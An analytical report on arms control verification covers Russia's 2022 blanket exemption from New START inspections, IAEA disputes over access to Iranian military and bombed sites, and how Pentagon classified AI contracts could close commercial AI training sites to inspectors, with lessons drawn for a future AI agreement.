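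## How Russia ended New START inspections

In August 2022 Russia closed all its New START sites to American inspectors, using a clause that the US government had understood to cover temporary problems at individual bases. Russia did not have to leave the treaty to do this, and for the first six months it claimed to be complying. No more inspections took place before the treaty expired in February 2026.

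### From the pandemic pause to the August notice

Inspections had already stopped in March 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to pause them because of COVID-19. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections before the pause, about as many as the annual quotas allowed, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a summary published for the American Society of International Law. The first talks on resuming inspections took place in mid-2021, according to Bugos's *Russia Suspends New START* (2023). The two sides had still not agreed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Their Bilateral Consultative Commission, which dealt with practical problems under the treaty, had last met in October 2021, according to AP's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023).

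In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause in inspections, and in August it told Russia that it intended to carry one out. Both sides agree that the American notice came before Russia's reply, but the State Department dates the notice to 8 August and the reply to 9 August, while Russia dates its reply to 8 August. *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (JURIST, 2022) reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the notice "worked as the trigger" and called it a provocation.

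Russia invoked paragraph 5 of Section I in Part Five of the treaty's Protocol. Under that paragraph, reproduced in dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures*, the host "may temporarily exempt from inspection activities appropriate facilities" in "exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". Russia exempted every site open to inspection, as well as the sites used for exhibitions, where each side showed the other its new or converted weapons.

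The paragraph sets no time limit, does not limit how many facilities a host may exempt, and does not define an exceptional case. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes a narrower purpose, to protect facilities involved in operations "unrelated to the U.S.-Russian strategic relationship". Its examples include a base damaged by a natural disaster. This American document describes the purpose as agreed by both sides, but the paragraph itself does not include the restriction.

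### Russia's reasons and the American replies

Russia's main complaint was unequal access. In *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry said that normal flights to the United States had stopped, that American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, and that countries along the route had tightened their visa rules. It said American inspectors faced no such obstacles on their way to Russia. The ministry also cited COVID-19, with more than 120,000 new cases a day in the United States, and objected that Washington was trying to restart inspections "without prior arrangement". It promised to lift the exemption as soon as the two sides solved these problems.

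The State Department replied that its sanctions were "fully compatible" with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspections, according to Bugos's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (2022). American officials later added that Russian inspectors had the necessary visas and usable routes for their planes, and could also take commercial flights. Russia could have tested these assurances by giving notice of its own inspection. Its objection about prior arrangement had little basis in the treaty, which required only 32 hours' notice. After a two-year pause by mutual consent, however, it was reasonable to want some agreement on health rules.

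Closing Russian bases to inspection did not help Russian inspectors reach American ones, so Russia's complaint about travel explains the exemption only if Russia meant the exemption as leverage. MacDonald (2022), in *Russia’s Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control*, called the complaint disingenuous because governments can make exceptions to sanctions for treaty inspections. She thought Russia more likely feared letting Americans into its military sites during the invasion, given American support for Ukraine. She was inferring this motive, but Russia later gave a similar reason. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, quotes the Kremlin calling American inspection requests "openly cynical" because Ukraine had tried to strike the same facilities, which Moscow alleged it did with American help. Iran made a similar argument when it suspended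 cooperation with the IAEA after attacks on its nuclear sites in 2025.

Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst quoted by dfnc.ru, offered a more procedural explanation, saying that Moscow wanted the commission to agree on formal terms for resuming inspections. Russia's refusal to attend the commission's next meeting counts against that explanation.

The war would have been a better ground for an exemption than travel problems. Russia could plausibly have exempted its bomber bases, because an air base supporting military operations would have qualified as an exceptional case and Russia was using its long-range bombers to fire missiles at Ukraine. It would have had more trouble justifying closing missile silos and submarine bases to inspectors, since their nuclear missiles were not being used in the war.

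### From exemption to suspension

The commission was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia called off the session days beforehand. It said the decision had come from "the political level". Russia refused to reschedule, although the Protocol required a session within 45 days of the proposed date.

On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia had broken the treaty twice, by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the meeting. It called the exemption "invalid" because the clause applied to "specific conditions at a specific facility or facilities", and Russia had cited none. The department concluded in its report, quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the United States "cannot certify" Russian compliance. Bloomberg's *US accuses Russia of breaching the New START nuclear arms treaty* reports that the Russian ambassador, Anatoly Antonov, blamed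 a Western "hybrid war" for the situation.

The State Department's finding concerned access, not the number of weapons Russia had. The department thought that Russia was probably within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, and that its noncompliance did not threaten American security interests. But Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, in September 2022, so two undeclared warheads would have put it over the limit, though so small an excess would have had no military importance.

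On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The treaty had no provision for suspension, so Russia relied on general treaty law. The Vienna Convention allows a party to suspend a two-party treaty if the other party commits a material breach or, in narrow circumstances, if conditions change fundamentally. Russia claimed both grounds. It said the United States had breached the treaty by not letting it confirm the conversion of 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers to non-nuclear roles. The United States replied that it had exhibited the converted weapons and that Russia could examine them. Russia also said conditions had fundamentally changed because the United States now sought Russia's "strategic defeat".

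Putin's conditions for returning to the treaty were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. Easing flights and visas for Russian inspectors would not have met either condition. Heather Williams, an American arms control researcher, thought Russia had tried to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, another researcher, called the suspension "a political decision" that followed from bad relations.

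The United States declared the suspension "legally invalid", meaning that it considered Russia still bound by the treaty. In March 2023 it stopped giving Russia its six-monthly data update, and in June it stopped sending routine notifications about its forces. It called these steps countermeasures. In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's breach. It must be proportionate and must aim to bring the other state back into compliance.

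The US countermeasures did not bring Russia back into compliance. They withheld information that Russia had already shown it could do without, and they did not let American inspectors see any more of Russia's missiles. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, also justified them by saying that Russia should not keep benefiting from a treaty it refused to follow.

The treaty gave no court or arbitrator the power to decide whether a blanket exemption was valid. The commission consisted only of the two parties, and Russia would not attend. A ruling against Russia would not have let American inspectors enter a base without Russia's permission, but it would have made it harder for other governments to treat the dispute as one country's word against another's.

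### What each side could still learn

The August exemption stopped inspections but not the exchange of information. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports 24,296 notifications by 18 August 2022, and the total had reached 25,449 by 1 February 2023. The two countries therefore exchanged about seven a day between those dates, slightly above the average over the treaty's life. Most of this exchange ended over the following months.

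| Source of information | After August 2022 | After June 2023 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | None | None | No right to inspect |
| Six-monthly data | Exchanged | Withheld by both sides | No duty to exchange |
| Routine notifications | Exchanged | Withheld by both sides | No duty to exchange |
| Satellites | In use, with interference banned | In use, with the ban in dispute | In use, without the treaty's ban on interference |

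Even before the suspension, Stefanovich observed that both countries had managed without inspections since 2020 and were fairly satisfied with satellites and notifications. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, which were the main thing inspectors had gone to check. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that both countries' deployed strategic forces would roughly double if each missile and bomber carried as many warheads as it could. Much of that increase could happen without new missiles that satellites would detect.

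Russia said it would voluntarily stay within the treaty's limits until the treaty expired and would keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In May 2023 the United States published its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, although it considered itself no longer legally obliged to share them with Russia. These statements helped each side plan, but neither could check the other's warhead figures on site.

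A government that relied on satellites to monitor closed AI sites would know less than one monitoring missiles, because it would receive no equivalent of a launch notification when a training run started.

### After the treaty expired

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a time after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but the United States did not take up the offer, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an October 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Even if accepted, the offer would not have restored inspections.

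It is unclear whether the two countries reached an informal understanding. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast released two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Such a deal would have run out in August. Kommersant later wrote that no unofficial arrangement existed.

The two sides also disagree about who should join a new treaty. President Trump wants one that includes China. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, China has little reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Russia still wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. On 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised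 a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cutting arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). At the end of 2026, neither the United States nor Russia has a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear bases.

### How a treaty could limit exemptions

A drafter could start with a time limit. For example, if each exemption ended after 30 days and the host could not exempt the same site again for several months, a temporary closure could not become permanent. Governments would probably resist this because wars can last longer than that. The United States also has reasons to want flexibility, since it flies bombers in combat from bases that New START opened to inspection.

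If New START had capped exemptions at, for example, a tenth of a country's bases at once, Russia's notice covering all of them would have been a clear breach, whatever "exceptional" meant. An AI agreement could similarly cap the computing capacity that a country closes to inspectors. A government at war might still reject any cap, arguing that its enemy could attack more sites than the cap allowed it to close.

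Disputes over exemptions also need to be resolved quickly. The United States took almost six months after the August notice to declare Russia in breach, and nearly two 90-day AI training runs could be completed in that time. A standing panel could rule on an exemption within days, but the host might have to defend the exemption by telling outsiders about current military operations, which is the kind of information the exemption is meant to protect.

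If exemptions had automatic consequences, no ruling would be needed. The earlier START treaty counted every deployed missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, even if a particular missile carried fewer. A new treaty could count missiles as fully loaded only at exempted bases. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, so it would have exceeded the limit of 1,550 as soon as it exempted a base where even a few missiles carried less than a full load. An AI agreement could count every chip at a site closed to inspectors as if it spent all its time on restricted training, and deduct that computing from the country's allowance.

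A host could then still close a site without proving its reasons, but it would have to give up capacity elsewhere. States already near their limits would be hard to persuade, and an honest government whose base had flooded would lose as much capacity as one hiding a violation. The rule also would not constrain a government that preferred to abandon the treaty. Russia suspended New START only six months after invoking the exemption, and it might have done so sooner under a stricter clause.

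## Nuclear inspectors at military sites in Iran

Iran and the IAEA disagree about whether Iran ever agreed to let nuclear inspectors into military sites, whereas Russia closed bases that it had agreed to open. Since 2025 Iran has also argued that inspectors cannot enter sites its enemies have bombed.

### Whether safeguards cover military sites

Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1974. The agreement covers nuclear material in all peaceful activities and makes no exception for military sites, so hiding uranium at a military base would breach it just as hiding it in a factory would. Iran's Additional Protocol, which also lets the IAEA request access to undeclared locations, does not contain the exclusion for national security activities found in the United States' protocol.

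Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that his agency had access "without making distinctions between military and civilian locations", according to The Times of Israel's *UN atomic energy agency*. An Iranian government spokesman had just called inspections of military sites a "dream".

Mohammad Jamali, quoted by the Financial Tribune, made a narrower legal argument that year. He said a visit to a military site could be valid only under the Additional Protocol, because the 2015 nuclear deal did not mention military activities. The deal does mention them, in a provision that access requests "will not be aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities" (*UNSC Res 2231*, adopted in July 2015). This provision limits the purpose of a request but does not exclude any location.

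Jamali's point about the protocol was also a significant concession, since Iran was applying the protocol at the time. His point became stronger in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying it. The IAEA has since had to rely on the 1974 agreement, under which it can request a special inspection. States can resist those too, as North Korea did in 1993 when it refused one at two sites that it described as military.

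The IAEA's legal position is weakest where a state does weapons research without nuclear material. An army laboratory that tests bomb explosives around a substitute metal has no uranium for inspectors to account for. The Security Council dealt with this in 2010 by requiring Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to all the sites, equipment, people and documents it requested, as recorded in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

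The IAEA has used its claimed right sparingly. In August 2017 the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, pressed the agency to inspect Iranian military sites. IAEA officials privately told journalists that they were not seeking inspections because they had no evidence to justify them, according to The Algemeiner's *Top Iranian Official Denounces UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Yukiya Amano* (2017). Requests without evidence would have supported Iran's suspicion that inspectors were collecting military secrets for Washington. But making no requests made it easier over time for Iran to treat its military sites as closed.

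### Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran where Iran makes conventional explosives. IAEA inspectors visited it twice in 2005, saw nothing unusual in the buildings they entered, and took samples that showed no nuclear material. They had not yet identified the building that later caused a dispute, and did not visit it.

Other governments later gave the IAEA satellite images and other information indicating that Iran had installed a large steel cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder was reportedly designed to contain the blast of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Scientists can use such a chamber to test how evenly explosives compress a mock bomb core. According to the IAEA's information, the building was in use until late 2003.

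In February 2012 the IAEA asked for access to this location, and Iran did not grant it until September 2015. Satellite images taken during those 43 months appeared to show workers covering the main building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and washing it out with large amounts of liquid. The workers also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

Iran and the IAEA finally agreed on a separate, confidential arrangement. Iranian staff collected samples by wiping surfaces in the building, while the IAEA monitored them and analysed the samples. On 20 September 2015, within days of the sampling, Amano and his head of safeguards walked through the building. This was the IAEA's first visit there, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015). They found signs of recent renovation, an oddly shaped floor and an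 incomplete ventilation system, but no cylinder.

Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no trace of explosives or of the chemicals used to make them. They did contain two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be chemically processed, which the IAEA considered too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. New satellite images supported the earlier indications of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000. The IAEA concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's explanation, and that the work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify.

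Critics objected mainly that Iran, the country under suspicion, had collected the evidence itself. Iran's atomic energy organisation said that no IAEA officials had been present, while Amano insisted that the sampling took place under IAEA responsibility and monitoring. The press report *IAEA completes investigation into Iran's nuclear past*, archived by News Sniffer, raises the question of how both statements could be true. One possible explanation is that the IAEA monitored the sampling by camera, although cameras record only what is in view.

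Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Confirms Integrity of Iran's Parchin Sampling Process* (2015) quotes Amano defending the result. He said that the samples came from places of interest to the IAEA and that an established process had authenticated them. Who takes the sample matters less if inspectors choose the spot, watch the swabbing and keep track of the sample afterward. The findings also give Amano some support, because an Iranian team able to rig the samples would presumably have left out the uranium and included some explosives.

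People also disagreed about the findings. FDD's *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016) cites a report that American officials thought the particles were probably connected with past weapons work. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* treats the missing cylinder as a reason to doubt the original allegation. That inference is weak because the cylinder could have been removed during years of renovation. The evidence for weapons tests is also incomplete, since a satellite image of a cylinder does not show what anyone did inside it.

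The delay probably damaged the inspection more than the sampling method did. Even if IAEA staff had taken the samples themselves, they would have been swabbing surfaces that workers had already rebuilt and washed. Another government could conclude from the case that it can refuse access for years, clean the site, and then offer a supervised visit. However, the cleaning was visible in satellite images and left Iran under more suspicion.

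### The 24-day clock

The nuclear deal of July 2015 between Iran and six powers set a deadline for disputes of this kind. If the IAEA suspected prohibited activity at an undeclared location, it first had to tell Iran why and ask for an explanation. If the explanation did not satisfy it, it could request access in writing. The timetable then ran as follows:

1. For up to 14 days, Iran and the IAEA tried to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern.
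2. If they failed, a joint commission of the deal's members had 7 days to consult and to advise on what Iran should do.
3. Iran had 3 more days to carry it out.

The commission had eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. A decision needed five votes, and Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, China and Russia therefore could not block one without a Western member. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four Western members needed one more vote to reach five.

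Only the IAEA could start the process, according to INSS, an Israeli research institute. Unlike a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the process did not require a government to make a public accusation. The IAEA still depended on governments for much of its information, as it had at Parchin.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts the procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that some had expected. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, defended the procedure, arguing that no other international agreement gave the IAEA a similar way to force access to suspicious sites. The 24-day limit was also far shorter than the 43-month delay at Parchin. It was a maximum for disputes, and the Additional Protocol's much shorter notice periods still applied.

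The limit was looser than it looked. It began only with the written request for access. The questions and answers that came before the request had no deadline, and they would have warned Iran that inspectors were interested in a site. The procedure did not require Iran to leave the site untouched in the meantime. The commission could also decide on an alternative to a visit. The IAEA appears never to have taken a dispute through the full procedure, so how well it works in practice is unknown.

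### What can disappear in 24 days

A secret enrichment plant would be hard to remove in 24 days because it needs rows of centrifuges, piping and a power supply, and uranium escapes in particles too small to see. The IAEA (2022) reported man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian locations, apparently long after work there had ended. Workshops and explosives tests that use no nuclear material are easier to hide, because a crew can take away the equipment and repair the room.

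The nuclear deal prohibited Iran from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosives, but inspectors cannot detect such simulations by taking swabs. When the IAEA asked in 2015 about computer modelling of high explosives, Iran replied that the work had a strong conventional military side and that it could not discuss it. The IAEA still concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete. It relied on information from other governments and noted similarities with studies that Iranians had published, neither of which required a visit to the computers.

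An operator can stop an AI training run within minutes and remove the records it controls within hours, so a 24-day wait is far too long for an inspector who wants to see a run in progress. The wait is also more than a quarter of a 90-day run. A government whose run was 66 days old when the request arrived could finish it and move the model elsewhere before admitting inspectors.

Parchin was in one respect an easier case than a data centre would be, because satellites recorded the cleaning but could not show files being deleted. Most of the remaining evidence would be outside the operator's control, such as a power company's meter readings or copies of logs held by somebody else. A commercial data centre leaves many such records, but a military site with its own generators and network may leave almost none unless an agreement requires an outside body to hold copies from the start. A duty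 to preserve records would also have to begin with the first request for an explanation, because that request would warn the host.

### Access after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required the country's Supreme National Security Council to approve any further inspections. The IAEA has maintained ever since that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

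In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The IAEA (2025) told its governing board that November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. They did not get into the damaged ones. On 20 November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding full compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

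In February 2026 Iran wrote to the IAEA that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". The IAEA had meanwhile seen regular traffic outside a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored highly enriched uranium. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped completely. They resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

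American and Iranian officials briefly seemed close to an arrangement in June. Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return, but the next day Tehran denied any plan for visits to the bombed sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). Fighting resumed in July. In August, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not inspect damaged facilities without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). The demand was reasonable in principle, since safeguards agreements lack detailed rules for newly bombed sites. But the Cairo agreement had supplied such rules for the 2025 attacks, and Iran had cancelled it.

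In September, Iran's ambassador argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He cited the Vienna Convention's rules on impossibility and on a fundamental change of circumstances, the latter of which Russia had used to justify suspending New START. He also pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors over safety, which is a fair answer to the claim that inspections could have continued under bombardment.

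His argument does not cover most of what Iran has refused. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026 but let inspectors in at the start of June, so an attack does not in itself make a visit impossible. Thirteen declared facilities had escaped damage in June 2025, yet Bushehr was the only place inspectors reached in the months before the IAEA's June 2026 report. Iran has never told the IAEA the exact location of its newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran says the plant was attacked, but inspectors cannot confirm this without knowing where it is. The IAEA offered to examine the plant's design in an office in Tehran, away from the danger at the site, but still had no access to the design by September.

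In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out of Iranian sites. The United States had an interest in that question, since its forces had bombed some of the sites. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

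Iran's security objection is stronger than its legal one. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN inspectors not allowed to visit damaged nuclear sites* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that the request to visit the sites was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. He offered no evidence. But the United States sits on the board that the IAEA reports to, and an accurate report on what survived, and where, would help an attacker choose its next targets. Managed access cannot fully solve this problem, because inspectors need to establish the amount and location of the uranium, which is information an attacker could use.

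The IAEA has softened its tone but kept its position. A report of 13 November acknowledged an "unprecedented situation" and proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Gharibabadi replied within days that Iran would allow no access to the damaged facilities until the war had permanently ended and its conditions had been met. The IAEA has not verified about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since June 2025 and can no longer account for its location.

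An AI agreement would face the same objection if a declared data centre came under attack. The centre's location would already be known, but the number of surviving chips could be a valuable secret. A gap as long as Iran's, about 17 months by mid-November 2026, would leave time for five consecutive 90-day training runs. Governments could agree beforehand on how inspectors would return after an attack, starting with undamaged sites and documents held elsewhere, and on which findings would be kept from the attacker. Iran and the IAEA had to negotiate their rules after the bombing, and those rules lasted ten weeks.

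## Classified contracts and commercial AI facilities

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies are SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are at Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Companies train these models in commercial data centres, so the agreements raise the question of when such a centre becomes a national security site.

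A classified contract alone does not seem to close a company's AI facilities to inspectors. As announced, the agreements cover copies of models on government networks and leave the training sites as open as before. Inspectors start to lose access to a site when classified data or jobs move into it, and how much they lose depends mainly on whether the company keeps that work on separate machines.

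### From the first contracts to the May agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to prototype military AI tools. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a department-wide AI platform for unclassified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026).

iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was the only AI company whose models were available in classified settings, and only through third parties. One route was Maven, a military system supplied by the software company Palantir. Fortune (2026) describes a wider group of firms that help the government use commercial models on confidential data, a market that one founder estimates at about $2 billion. The company that trains a model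 may therefore have little to do with running the classified copy, so an inspector might need to question both the developer and the operator.

xAI and OpenAI reached their own deals for classified use in late February. The May agreements then widened the group to eight, though some of the companies were still finalising details on the day of the announcement. The list mixes different kinds of business. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services and could supply buildings and machines as well as software, while Reflection had not yet publicly released a model when Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, questioned its selection in July.

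### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for all lawful purposes. Talks broke down, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop its contractors from using the company's products.

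The courts split over the two designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one, having earlier declined to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court's reluctance to manage "how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war. An American court would probably be at least as reluctant to order the Pentagon to open a classified AI site to foreigners.

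The Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by 10 September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It later said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

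Anthropic still sells to the government outside the Pentagon. Under an agreement of 27 October, it offers Claude to federal, state and local bodies at a discount, with environments for sensitive but unclassified work, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that all military use has ended. Breaking Defense noted reports in May that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. When an interviewer asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said "not for sort of war activities" and not for the tasks Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer was narrower than the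 Pentagon's earlier statement.

The litigation also produced unusually clear evidence about what a developer can see after handing over a model. The government first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into its technology on national security systems. The *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026) found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". In the appeal, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, Anthropic's model for government use, after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A developer in this position could show inspectors how it made a model, but not how the armed forces used it.

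### Five steps towards a closed site

Classified work can involve a company in several ways, and each has its own rules. The table gives the main American ones.

| Step | Main rules | What becomes secret | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copied to a government network | Executive Order 13526 on classified information; Pentagon cloud security requirements | Requests, answers and logs | Cleared people at the network's own site; no change at the training site |
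| Cleared staff | Executive Order 12968 on access to classified information | What those employees learn from government work | No change |
| A facility clearance | National Industrial Security Program rules | Nothing by itself | Ordinary visitors, under the company's own rules |
| A secure room | The same rules, plus Intelligence Community Directive 705 for intelligence work | Whatever staff store, display or discuss there | Cleared people; others with permission and an escort, once staff have put secrets away |
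| Classified data used in training | Executive Order 13526; government approval of the computer system | The data and very probably the new model weights | Cleared people, wherever the job runs |

Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and a cleared person may see a particular secret only if they need it for official work. Cleared engineers could still meet foreign inspectors, but they would have to leave the government work out of their answers. This should not hinder inspectors much at a training site with only a few cleared staff.

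A facility clearance is an approval of a company, based on matters such as who owns and manages it, and does not itself control entry to the company's buildings. To obtain one, a company must be sponsored by a government agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance. Some cleared companies keep no classified material on their own premises and send their staff to government buildings instead.

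For this reason an AI agreement should not exempt "cleared facilities". The exemption would cover ordinary offices and halls, and the number of cleared sites may grow. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, plans a new type of contract to speed up clearances for startups.

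A secure room closes off a space, but usually a small one. The rules cover the room's walls, locks, alarms and electronic emissions, and do not apply outside it. They also allow for uncleared visitors, so a foreign inspector could in principle walk through after staff had locked away the papers and blanked the screens. As with the covered computers at a chemical plant, the inspector would see the machines but not what they were computing.

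Training on classified data would change a site the most. So far, models on classified networks have processed secret documents to answer questions but have not been trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train military versions of AI models in data centres approved for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials would first test the training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives a similar account, but both rely on the same article in MIT Technology Review, which cites an unnamed official.

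A model trained on intelligence reports could reproduce parts of them, so officials would almost certainly treat its weights as secret. They would also have to protect every machine that held the data during training. But the plan is to train a copy of an existing model. If the company trained the original at an ordinary data centre and sent the copy to an approved one for this training, the ordinary data centre would still be open to inspection.

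The government cannot classify a company's model just because it is powerful. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that a company trained with its own money on its own data would not normally qualify. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, makes nuclear weapon designs secret even if a private person works them out. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, which would close far more to inspection than any contract announced so far.

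### Whether the agreements close training sites

The Pentagon's own announcement supports the narrow reading. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) describes deployment on "the Department's classified networks for lawful operational use" and mentions no company training site. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* also covers how the company's models will run. It says OpenAI will provide them only through the cloud, not on equipment in the field, and will use its own safety software and involve cleared OpenAI staff.

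The older contracts involve more contact than a software sale. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four of the 2025 agreements provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. A company that receives classified information from the Pentagon needs somewhere secure to keep it, but that could be one room in an office far from any cluster.

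This evidence is incomplete because many of the pages The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted, and they include only one contract for a classified deployment, OpenAI's. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her July letter that the Pentagon had not given Congress the terms of the May agreements, and she asked for the full text. An unpublished clause could restrict visits to a training site, although nobody has reported one.

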